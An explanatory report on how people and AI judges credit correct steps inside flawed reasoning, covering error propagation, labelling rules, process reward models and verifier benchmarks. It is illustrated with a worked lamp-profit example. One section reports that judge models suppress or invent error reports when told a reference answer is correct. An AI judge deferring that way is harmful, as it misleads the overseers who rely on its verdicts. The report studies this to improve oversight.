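# Can overseers credit correct steps inside misleading arguments without being misled?

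## What is a correct step inside a misleading argument?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, usually write out their reasoning before they answer. People and other models read that reasoning to decide how much to trust the answer, and developers train models by rewarding the kind of reasoning they want more of. The *judge* is the person or model that evaluates the reasoning. The *overseer* is whoever relies on the judge's verdicts to accept, reject or reward the AI system's work, and one person may be both. Often, most of the steps in the reasoning are correct, but one is wrong and the conclusion is false.

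An overseer who rejects every step of such an argument throws away useful work. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,000 wrong solutions that a model produced during training in mathematics. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average this correct opening made up 34% of the solution. On 8 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model failed all 32 attempts but reached a correct solution when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The model got 32 more tries from each opening, so extra attempts alone may explain part of this. In a smaller experiment in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), further training on 50 solutions with wrong final answers brought out a model's reasoning ability about as well as training on 50 with right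 ones.

Crediting the good steps is also dangerous, because a reader who finds several calculations correct may stop checking and believe the conclusion.

### The parts of an argument

In logic, an argument offers premises in support of a conclusion. In a long argument, intermediate conclusions become premises for later ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informal Logic*). A *step* is one statement in such a chain, together with the inference that should support it. Its *premises* are the given facts and earlier steps it relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the premises are earlier steps that together suffice to check a step, and removing any one of them makes the step uncheckable.

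The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Some researchers split reasoning at sentences or blank lines, and others have a model split it, according to Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025). The choice affects what gets credit, because a coarse split can put a mistake and a sound calculation in the same step.

An argument is *valid* if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Similarly, a single step is *locally valid* if it follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true.

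An example with lamps makes the remaining terms concrete. A shop buys 40 lamps at £15 each, sells 30 of them at £25 and sells the rest at £10. Someone argues as follows:

1. The lamps cost 40 × £15 = £600.
2. The first sales bring in 30 × £25 = £750.
3. 40 − 30 = 20 lamps remain.
4. The remaining lamps bring in 20 × £10 = £200.
5. The profit is £750 + £200 − £600 = £350.
6. So the shop made a profit.

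Step 3 is the only *original error*, a mistake made in the step itself. Ten lamps remain, they bring in £100, and the true profit is £250. Steps 4, 5 and 6 are *propagated errors* because each is locally valid but rests, directly or through other steps, on the mistake in step 3. Mukherjee and colleagues call original errors "native" errors and propagated errors "accumulation" errors.

An original error can misstate a given fact or make a faulty inference. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra example with both. A model first miscopies the fraction 2/5 from the question as 3/5. It then makes a faulty inference, turning x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 into 5x = 9x − 20, where the last number should be 21. Finally, it solves that equation correctly to get x = 5. Only this last step is a pure propagated error.

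Researchers disagree about how to label steps like 4, 5 and 6. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) mark a locally valid step wrong if it adopts an earlier error as a fact, but not merely because an earlier step was wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of any single step after an error as ill-defined.

### Truth, validity and support

Much of the difficulty in crediting a step comes from confusing three questions: whether its statement is true, whether it follows from its premises, and whether it supports the conclusion. The first two have different answers for the lamps.

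| Step | Is the statement true? | Does it follow from its premises? | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost is £600 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 2. First sales bring £750 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 3. 20 lamps remain | No | No | Original error |
| 4. They bring £200 | No | Yes | Propagated error |
| 5. Profit is £350 | No | Yes | Propagated error |
| 6. The shop made a profit | Yes | Yes | Propagated error, true statement |

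A statement can also be true without following from anything the argument supplies. This happens often when a model has to reason from a document. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a collection of such reasoning with a label on every step. A step is accepted only if the document states its claims or they follow from the document by valid deduction. A true fact that the model remembers from elsewhere fails this test, as does a claim that turns "possibly" into "certainly". A judge who reports "this does not follow" has therefore not yet said whether the claim is true.

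A step can support one conclusion without supporting another. Steps 1 and 2 are both true, and together they establish step 6. The first 30 lamps alone brought in £150 more than the whole stock cost, so the shop made a profit whatever happened to the rest. But the two steps don't establish a profit of £350, or any other exact figure, because that depends on what the remaining lamps sold for. An overseer who credits steps 1 and 2 therefore has good grounds for believing step 6, by a shorter route than the one in the argument, and no grounds for believing step 5. Informal logic, the study of everyday argument, has terms for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates *relevant* premises, which give a conclusion some support, from *sufficient* ones, which give it enough. Steps 1 and 2 are relevant to the exact profit but not sufficient to establish it.

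Labelling instructions do not always keep these questions apart. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. This definition combines a test of truth with a test of usefulness. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a "neutral" label, alongside positive and negative, for steps that were subtly misleading and for poor suggestions that were still technically valid. This label at least records steps that are valid but do little for the solution, or even harm it.

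The difference also appears in automated judges. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for models built on the same base. Models trained to predict whether a step would lead to the right answer were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained on validity labels.

A bad argument doesn't prove that its conclusion is false, because whether a claim is true is separate from whether the argument supports it. Step 6 is an example, and such cases are common in real model output. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by leading models to very hard physics questions and found a reasoning error in 107 of them. Of those 107, 24 (22%) still reached the correct final answer. The share was 49.5% in the test set of Pham and colleagues, but they picked cases on which model judges had disagreed, so that figure doesn't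 estimate the rate in ordinary output. An overseer who finds a flaw should stop believing the argument, but should use other evidence to decide whether to disbelieve the conclusion.

### Omissions

An *omission* is a missing premise or piece of evidence without which the conclusion lacks support. Suppose the shop also paid £300 for delivery, and a corrected version of the argument leaves this out. In that version, 10 lamps remain, the last sales bring in £100 and the profit is £250. All the arithmetic is right, but the shop actually lost £50, because the profit calculation relied on the unstated and false premise that the lamps were the only cost.

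A judge cannot object to everything an argument leaves unstated, because all arguments leave things out. Lee and Hockenmaier discuss the harmless kind of gap. If a step is deleted from a correct solution, the next step may puzzle the reader, but it is still valid because the reader can derive it from what remains. How much a writer may skip is a matter of taste. In one set of science explanations, annotators for one project marked the statement that a part of something is present in that thing as necessary, and annotators for another did not. Yeadon and colleagues chose a lenient rule for their physics solutions, under which an unsupported but plausible claim, or an omitted proof, does not count as false merely because the justification is incomplete. That rule is sensible for finding the first false statement, but it would also pass an argument in which every sentence is true and the problem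 is what was left out.

### Outcome supervision, process supervision and verifiers

Developers can train a model on feedback about its answers or about its reasoning. *Outcome supervision* uses only the final answer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally describes a learner that has the whole argument but receives no information on whether any particular step was correct. In the lamp example, the effect depends on the question. If it was "How much profit did the shop make?", the answer £350 is wrong and the feedback counts against all the steps behind it, including the two correct ones. If it was "Did the shop make a profit?", the answer is right and the feedback favours all six steps, including the incorrect step 40 − 30 = 20.

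*Process supervision* gives feedback on the individual steps of a solution. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution is wrong, feedback on the outcome shows only that there is at least one mistake, while feedback on the process also shows where it is. The benefit may be larger when the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues counted reasoning errors separately in solutions with correct answers because developers can easily filter out wrong answers but have much more trouble filtering out wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. The drawback of process supervision is that someone has to read and label the steps.

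A *step-level verifier* is a model that takes over this labelling. It reads a solution and gives each step a score, often an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. When developers use the scores to train another model, or to choose among several candidate solutions, they call the verifier a *process reward model*; *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers both uses. The scores can mean different things, because some verifiers learn from labels of correctness and others from estimates of how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from a given step onward. If the question is only whether the shop made a profit, step 3 hardly lowers the chance of a correct "yes", so a verifier trained on such estimates could reasonably score it high.

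### Overcrediting and undercrediting

*Overcrediting* is giving a step or an argument more credit than it deserves, and *undercrediting* is giving it less. In the lamp example, a judge might overcredit by missing the subtraction error in step 3, taking £200 for the actual revenue because the multiplication in step 4 is right, or accepting £350 because nearly all the steps are correct. A judge who knows that £350 is wrong might undercredit by marking steps 1 and 2 as faulty, or by concluding that the shop made no profit at all.

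The same judge can overlook real errors and report false ones, depending on what it believes about the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI models the same physics solutions with different reference answers, and told the models each time that the reference answer was known to be correct. When it matched a solution's own wrong answer, the models reported an error in the reasoning 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference answer. The researchers then paired 50 correct solutions with a wrong reference answer. Reports of an error rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly faulted solutions the model placed the supposed mistake at a step in the middle of the reasoning. Some deference is understandable because the models were told the reference answers were correct, but they were also told that a correct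 answer does not imply sound reasoning.

Even a judge without such a bias can be right about most steps and wrong about the whole argument. In a chain like the lamp argument, the given facts establish the conclusion only if every step follows from its premises. A judge who approves all six steps as locally valid is right about five of them (83%) but has still endorsed a profit of £350. Longer arguments make this worse. If a judge gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step right in about 74% of six-step arguments but only about 13% of forty-step ones. A strict rule for combining the verdicts, such as rejecting any argument with one step that looks bad, guards against overcrediting, but it also rejects a whole argument whenever the judge mistakes a good step for a bad one.

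Assuming independence is also optimistic. You et al. describe how a judge that reads a whole chain at once can use an invalid early step to justify accepting a later one. A judge who has wrongly accepted "20 lamps remain" will find that the next three steps agree with it, and may take that agreement as confirmation.

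## Which steps after an error should count as correct?

A judge who catches the subtraction error in step 3 of the lamp argument still has three steps left to mark. Twenty lamps at £10 each would bring in £200, but there were never 20 lamps left. Researchers who build collections of marked reasoning have four main ways of handling such steps:

- Under the *prefix rule*, annotators mark steps as correct up to the first error. They then mark everything from the error onwards as wrong, or stop and leave the rest unlabelled.
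- Under *local validity*, a step is correct if it follows from its premises, true or not.
- A *three-way label* separates correct steps, original errors and propagated errors.
- A *value-based label* estimates the chance of still reaching the right answer from that point.

The table applies each rule to the lamps. The value-based label depends on the question, so it has two columns. Both columns assume that whoever continues the argument does not notice the mistake.

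| Step | Prefix rule | Local validity | Three-way label | Value, if asked "How much profit?" | Value, if asked "Was there a profit?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost is £600 | Correct | Valid | Correct | High | High |
| 2. First sales bring £750 | Correct | Valid | Correct | High | High |
| 3. 20 lamps remain | Wrong | Invalid | Original error | Low | High |
| 4. They bring £200 | Wrong or unlabelled | Valid | Propagated error | Low | High |
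| 5. Profit is £350 | Wrong or unlabelled | Valid | Propagated error | Low | High |
| 6. The shop made a profit | Wrong or unlabelled | Valid | Propagated error | Low | High |

Steps 4 and 6 both earn full credit under local validity and none under the prefix rule. Every rule gives the two steps the same label, although step 4 is false and step 6 is true. So an overseer can't use these rules to tell which of the later statements to believe. Someone has to check the statement itself or derive it another way, as step 6 can be derived from steps 1 and 2.

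### Stopping at the first error

The best-known use of the prefix rule is PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, which Lightman and colleagues released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In a small first phase, annotators labelled several alternatives for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen one that they had accepted. This often led to long runs of steps that were reasonable but made little progress. For the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first step they labelled negative. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no model solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method. Most of the solutions they read were wrong ones that the best verifier so far had rated highly.

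Only 13% of the second-phase solutions were correct, yet 74% of the labelled steps were. The stopping rule partly explains this gap, because a solution can have many positive labels but only one negative label.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error for practical reasons. They wanted a simple comparison with outcome supervision, and labelling later steps would have given process supervision an even greater information advantage. They also wanted the two methods to require similar labelling effort. Without an answer key, labellers already have to look for a solution's first mistake to judge whether it is correct, so recording where that mistake is takes little extra work.

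Later researchers gave a reason of principle for labelling only the first error. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions in which experts located the first error, if there was one. In their example, a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3. The algebra after that may follow every rule and still use the wrong number, so they call the correctness of those steps "ambiguous or debatable". Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

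*The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats correctness after an error as ill-defined and labels the argument so far instead of the single step. The label is 0 while the argument contains no error and 1 from the first error onwards. For the six lamp steps, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. These labels are well defined, but after step 3 they give no information about the step just added.

The same gap appears in training. Let p₁ be the probability that a verifier gives to step 1 being correct, and so on. In the standard training objective that Gadetsky and colleagues describe, a verifier learning from the lamp argument would maximise

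log p₁ + log p₂ + log(1 − p₃).

Steps 4, 5 and 6 do not appear in the training data. The verifier will still score such steps when someone uses it on a complete argument, but its training has not determined what those scores should mean.

The claim that correctness is ill-defined after an error seems too strong. "Correct" is ambiguous there, but the judge can remove the ambiguity by asking separately whether a step is true and whether it follows from earlier steps. Step 4 is definitely false, and it definitely follows from step 3. The argument from annotators' effort is better, since an annotator who has found one fatal mistake may have little reason to read on.

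Experts also don't always agree on where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, and added up to two more until three of them agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept from the hardest of their four problem sets, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the error-free ones but only 48% of those with an error. Yeadon and colleagues suspected that some of their physics solutions were ambiguous about where an error first becomes explicit. They repeated their analysis on 19 solutions for which human reviewers and a debate between AI models had both arrived at the same step as the final label. On these, models located the error more often in every condition, though the errors were probably also the clearest ones.

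### Judging later steps by their premises

Mukherjee and colleagues object that earlier work dealt with propagated errors only by discarding every step after the first mistake. They instead use the three-way label, which counts a step as correct only if it has no error of its own and all its premises are correct.

Discarding the steps after an error can lose a sound argument. Suppose the lamp argument had a seventh step, "In any case, £750 is more than £600, so the shop made a profit." This step relies only on steps 1 and 2, and it is the only sound argument for a profit in the text. Under the prefix rule it would be wrong or unlabelled, like everything else after step 3. Under the three-way label it is correct. It is also correct under local validity, but so are steps 4, 5 and 6, so an overseer who saw only those labels could not tell the sound argument from the broken one. The three-way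 label takes more effort because someone has to identify which earlier steps each step relies on. A later section describes how a verifier can do this.

Outside mathematics, a step often brings in a new fact as well as an inference. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) labels the two separately in REVEAL, a collection of 1,002 language-model answers to questions that need general knowledge. Annotators first mark whether a step is relevant to the question, and an irrelevant step does not count against the answer. If a step states a fact, they check whether passages from Wikipedia support it fully or partly, contradict it, or do neither. If a step draws an inference, they judge whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that all the outside facts are true. One answer in the paper gives Texas 39.53 million people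 and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The inference counts as correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

Jacovi and colleagues separated the tasks because checking a fact means reading a source closely, checking an inference means thinking about what the reasoning lacks, and doing both at once is harder. Even so, the five annotators for each answer agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on logic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

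A single verdict on each answer would leave out much of what the separate labels record. In the main part of the collection, 85% of the logical steps were correct, but only 200 of the 1,002 answers were correct throughout. Some of the other answers may have failed only because the Wikipedia search found no supporting passage.

However, REVEAL does not apply local validity throughout. It leaves the logical correctness of steps after an incorrect inference undefined, so a later step's label depends on what kind of mistake came before it. If the person arguing about the lamps had misread the number 20 from a stock list instead of subtracting wrongly, that would be an error of fact, and steps 4, 5 and 6 would count as logically correct. Because the mistake was in the subtraction, those steps have no label, although they use the same false number in the same way.

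### Labelling a step by where it leads

Value-based labels became popular through Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that needs no human to read the steps. A model completes a partial solution several times from a given step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. Zheng and colleagues describe a version in which the label is the estimated chance of reaching the known answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler version that counts the step as correct if any completion reaches that answer. If two of eight completions from a step are right, the first version labels the step 0.25 and the second labels it correct.

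Such labels can mark a wrong step as correct or a correct step as wrong. A model that continues from "20 lamps remain" may write "wait, 40 − 30 is 10" and arrive at the true profit of £250. Step 3 then counts as correct because a later step repaired it. On a hard problem, a weak model may fail every time it continues from a correct step, which then counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues had two models complete the same 1,000 solutions, and the labels matched on only 79% of the steps. They matched less often for longer solutions. So the labels partly measure the ability of the model completing the solutions.

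On difficult problems, a correct final answer is also weak evidence that the steps behind it are correct. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those for primary-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level problems.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes a check for repaired errors. A judge model reads both the step and its continuation, and marks the step as incorrect if the continuation had to fix a flaw that began there. Yang and colleagues dropped completions and had a reasoning model label each step directly. To compare the two approaches, they trained one verifier on each kind of label, using the same solutions with about a million steps. They tested both with best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers and the verifier keeps the one it scores highest. With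 64 candidates per problem, the verifier trained on value-based labels chose a right answer 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on the reasoning model's labels did so 78.6% of the time. The gain was modest, but producing the value-based labels had also taken about 23,000 hours of computing on specialised processors.

Value-based labels are still useful for deciding whether a partial solution is worth continuing, but they are a poor guide to whether the steps already written deserve credit.

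### Restating, using and correcting an error

Current reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, so correct and incorrect steps can alternate. Under Yang and colleagues' *error propagation* rule, a step is incorrect if it builds on earlier mistakes without correcting them or trying something new. Under their *error cessation* rule, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or begins a new, error-free approach. The seventh lamp step is an example of error cessation.

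They tested whether three existing verifiers could handle such reasoning, using solutions that all had correct final answers. Some solutions contained no errors, and the rest contained errors that the model later corrected.

| Verifier | Error-free solutions judged correct | Self-corrected solutions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

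Whether the lower figures are failures depends on what the judge is meant to assess. A judge who applied the prefix rule strictly would be right to reject a self-corrected solution, because it does contain an error. But an overseer who wants to know whether the final answer is well supported would reject many sound solutions by using that rule.

In *AudioProcessBench*, a collection of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao and colleagues also distinguish between restating an error and using it. They mark a step as correct if it only repeats or organises earlier claims, even if one of those claims is false. If a step uses the false claim to rule out an option or reach a conclusion, they mark it as incorrect and give it the error type of the original mistake. For example, if an early step reports a dog bark that is not in the recording, and a later step chooses an answer because of the bark,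 both count as errors about what the recording contains.

Two AI models produced the first version of these labels before human review. They were also instructed to count a false claim as correct if no later step relies on it and it does not appear in the final answer. This rule makes sense for finding the errors that did damage, but it makes "correct" mean something close to "harmless", and an overseer who reads it as "true" will give the step too much credit. In the lamp argument, a sentence that only repeated "so there are 20 lamps left" would count as correct.

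Zhao and colleagues also allow for degrees of correctness. They ask the models they test as judges to score each step from −1 to +1, and in the instructions they suggest about −0.6 to −0.8 for a propagated error when the original error scored between −0.8 and −1. An overseer could use such a scale to penalise the source of a mistake more heavily than the steps that inherit it.

AI agents act through tools such as search engines and command lines, so a step can be an action with lasting effects. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. A step scores +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also scores −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. This rule is meant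 to reduce ambiguity and avoid crediting steps that only carry a mistake forward. Two annotators working separately gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. Even under this rule, between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the source of the tasks.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the propagation rule helps a judge choose between runs. They used questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, with eight runs per question. A judge model first picked the runs it thought had succeeded, then chose among them using its own step labels. The table shows the share of questions where the chosen run was right. In the first column, the judge ignored the steps and took the first run it thought had succeeded.

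| Judge | Outcome only | Steps, with error propagation | Steps, each judged independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the propagation rule helps when the judge can reliably follow an error through later steps. The two stronger judges did better with the rule, and without it they did worse than when they ignored the steps completely. One plausible reason is that when each step is judged on its own, a run that goes wrong early and then continues competently collects many positive labels. The test was small, though. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 got two more questions right without the rule, while the other two judges got seven and three fewer, and only the drop of seven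 is large enough to matter much.

### How often an error reaches the answer

An error is no reason to reject a conclusion that does not depend on it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors feed into the final answer. They linked each step in 1,260 pieces of model reasoning to the earlier steps it uses. For competition mathematics and advanced science questions, a judge model marked each step as correct or incorrect, and the researchers followed the links from the incorrect ones. In models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% into a wrong one.

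AI models drew the links as well as judging the steps, which could bias the result. The best model's links scored 0.65 against networks drawn by hand, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. They scored 0.87 on 30 networks that the researchers checked by correcting the model's own output. A missing link can make an error look unused when the answer depends on it, so the 79.6% figure may be too high. However, it would have to be far too high for most errors to matter.

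Yeadon and colleagues describe similar cases in physics. In one solution, the model incorrectly gave a quantity called the Choi rank as one. Several steps later it calculated the rank correctly and went on to reach the correct result. Other errors were in claims that the question did not require, or carried through the algebra without changing the result.

The steps after an error can also be better than the ones before it. Lee and colleagues looked at places where a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement. The judge marked 64% of the original statements as correct, and 84% of the replacements. The replacements were also more likely to feed into a correct final answer (20% against 5%). A judge who stops at the first error never sees these corrections. Some false statements are deliberate, as in a proof by contradiction, where the writer assumes something false in order to refute it.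 Lee and colleagues found 161 such patterns and argue that what follows from a deliberate assumption needs different treatment from ordinary errors.

One response, used in *InT* (2026), is to have a model search for the first "critical error", a factual or logical mistake that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that no later step corrects or disputes. This definition excludes repaired errors like the one about the Choi rank. It may still include a mistake in a side branch that the model dropped without comment, because no later step disputes it.

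These findings count against treating the first error as fatal in long, exploratory reasoning. A first error in such reasoning is little evidence about the conclusion until someone has checked whether the conclusion depends on it. The lamp argument, by contrast, has no abandoned branches, and its profit calculation depends on step 3, so the error in that step removes the support for £350. An error has the same effect in a finished proof if the writer has kept only the steps that the result needs.

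The low share of harmful errors, 14.4%, is no reason to trust a particular piece of reasoning either, because long reasoning can contain many errors. If a solution had ten errors, each with an independent 14.4% chance of contributing to a wrong answer, the chance that at least one did would be about 79%. The true figure could be much lower because real errors are not independent, and several may lie in the same abandoned branch. An overseer who wants to keep the conclusion has to trace the steps it depends on.

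## How accurately do AI models judge the steps of flawed reasoning?

Tracing the steps behind a conclusion helps only if the judge can tell sound steps from faulty ones. Recent AI models label most steps correctly, even in difficult proofs. But they mislabel at least one step in many proofs, and weaker models accept most faulty steps. When a judge rejects a flawed argument, it often hasn't found the flaw.

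### How researchers test a judge

To test how well models judge steps, researchers need flawed arguments whose mistakes they already know. Some collect *natural errors*, which models make while trying to solve a problem, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. Others use *inserted errors*, which a person or a model adds to a correct solution. PRMBench, for example, uses solutions from PRM800K to which a model added errors. Inserting errors is easy, and the tester knows where they are. However, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. An early test, the 2023 FALLACIES study, used single faulty steps sorted into 232 types of fallacy, and the models of the time struggled to recognise them.

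Three kinds of score are common:

- *Step accuracy* is the share of steps that the judge labels correctly. Researchers often report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of correct steps accepted and the share of faulty steps flagged. A judge who accepts everything then scores only 50%.
- *First-error F1* combines two shares. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the exact first faulty step, and b the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The score is 2ab/(a + b), which is low unless both shares are high. A judge who accepts everything scores 0.
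- *Exact match* is the share of solutions in which the judge labels every step correctly.

The same judge can do well on one of these scores and poorly on another. Suppose the answer key for the lamp argument marks steps 3 to 6 as wrong because they contain the subtraction error or depend on it. The table shows how four judges would score.

| Steps the judge calls wrong | Steps labelled correctly | First error found? | Exact match? | Argument rejected? |
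|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 5 of 6 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 only | 3 of 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| None | 2 of 6 | No | No | No |

The second judge labels five of six steps correctly but identifies a correct multiplication as the mistake. The third finds the real mistake, but half its labels are scored as wrong because it judged the later steps by local validity. A low exact-match score can therefore result from either poor judgement or a different labelling rule.

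Exact match is also much stricter than step accuracy. Suppose a judge reads ten proofs of 14 steps each and mislabels one step in each of three proofs. Its step accuracy is 98% (137 of 140 steps), but its exact match score is only 70% (seven of ten proofs).

### LeanPRM-Bench

In the newest test, *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues used a computer program instead of human experts to label the steps. They asked Claude models to prove theorems in numbered steps, writing each step once in ordinary mathematical prose and once in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The models got no feedback from Lean, so the mistakes were their own. Lean then checked the formal steps in order.

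A formal step can fail just because the model wrote bad Lean code, so a second model classified each failure as a mathematical error or a formal one. The researchers kept flawed proofs only if the first failure was mathematical. They followed the prefix rule and labelled every step from the first failure onwards as wrong. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs labelled this way, half of them flawed, and the judges see only the prose.

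Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on their own benchmark and on four older ones. The table leaves out IMO-GradingBench, one of the older benchmarks, because it has human grades only for whole proofs. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench (exact match) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy on whole solutions) | ProcessBench (first-error F1) | PRMBench (first-error accuracy) |
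|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 |

Proofs in the full LeanPRM collection average about 14 steps. If mistakes were independent, a model with an exact-match score of 72% to 80% would label about 98% of individual steps correctly.

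Some of the remaining disagreements may be mistakes in the answer key. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of the steps that their method had marked as first errors, without showing it the labels. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps (43%) to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. A judge that labelled all 100 correct proofs perfectly but disagreed with the key on 43% of the flawed ones would score about 78%, close to the four models' scores. However, Claude Opus 5 is one of the models under test and may have missed real errors.

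One of the 26 proofs that all four models mislabelled is meant to show that, among any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four multiply to a perfect fourth power. Step 5 is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs, each multiplying to a perfect square. Lean rejected the formal version of this step, so the key marks it as the first error. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6.

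The prose of step 5 looks sound, however. Among any 513 such numbers, two must multiply to a square, so one can remove that pair and repeat. The error seems to start in step 6, which counts the square roots instead of the pairs. Two pairs can share a root, since 3 × 12 and 4 × 9 both equal 36. The two models that objected at step 6 may have been right, but the benchmark marks them wrong.

Another proof stops at step 19 without reaching its conclusion. Step 19 only introduces a name for a sum, but the key marks it as wrong because the proof ends there. All four commercial models accepted all 19 steps. They may have been right about every step, even though the proof doesn't establish the theorem.

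The labels are noisy but still useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to judge steps. Its reward was mainly the share of correct steps it accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps it flagged, so giving every step the same label earned nothing on most flawed proofs. Its exact-match score rose from 48.2% to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% after the same amount of training on PRM800K's human labels. Training the model to solve problems raised its solving rate from 30.0% to 47.5% but left its judging score almost unchanged, at 48.3%.

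The benchmark shares its method and its proof-writing models with the training data, so results on other tests matter more. On Hard2Verify, the model trained on Lean labels scored 72.8% and the one trained on PRM800K scored 63.1%. On ProcessBench, the Lean-trained model scored lower, at 74.9% to the other's 83.0%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the labelling rules explain most of that gap, because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In a longer training run, the number of solutions in which the model objected before the marked error grew from 158 to 379. That fits their explanation, but nobody has checked whether those early objections were right.

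### How much the older benchmarks still show

ProcessBench no longer separates good judges well, since a small model with suitable training scores about as high as the commercial models. PRMBench separates them even less. The four commercial models all score between 47% and 49%, and so does Qwen3-8B, a small open model that wasn't trained as a judge. Since such different models score almost the same, something other than ability is probably limiting their scores. Perhaps the exact position of many inserted errors is debatable.

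For Hard2Verify, a more demanding benchmark, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as right only if it was correct, properly justified and not derived from an earlier mistake. The flawed solutions still contained many correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, although only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

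The table gives a selection of the 2025 scores, again in percentages.

| Judge | Steps (balanced accuracy) | Whole solutions (balanced accuracy) | First error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 2.5 |

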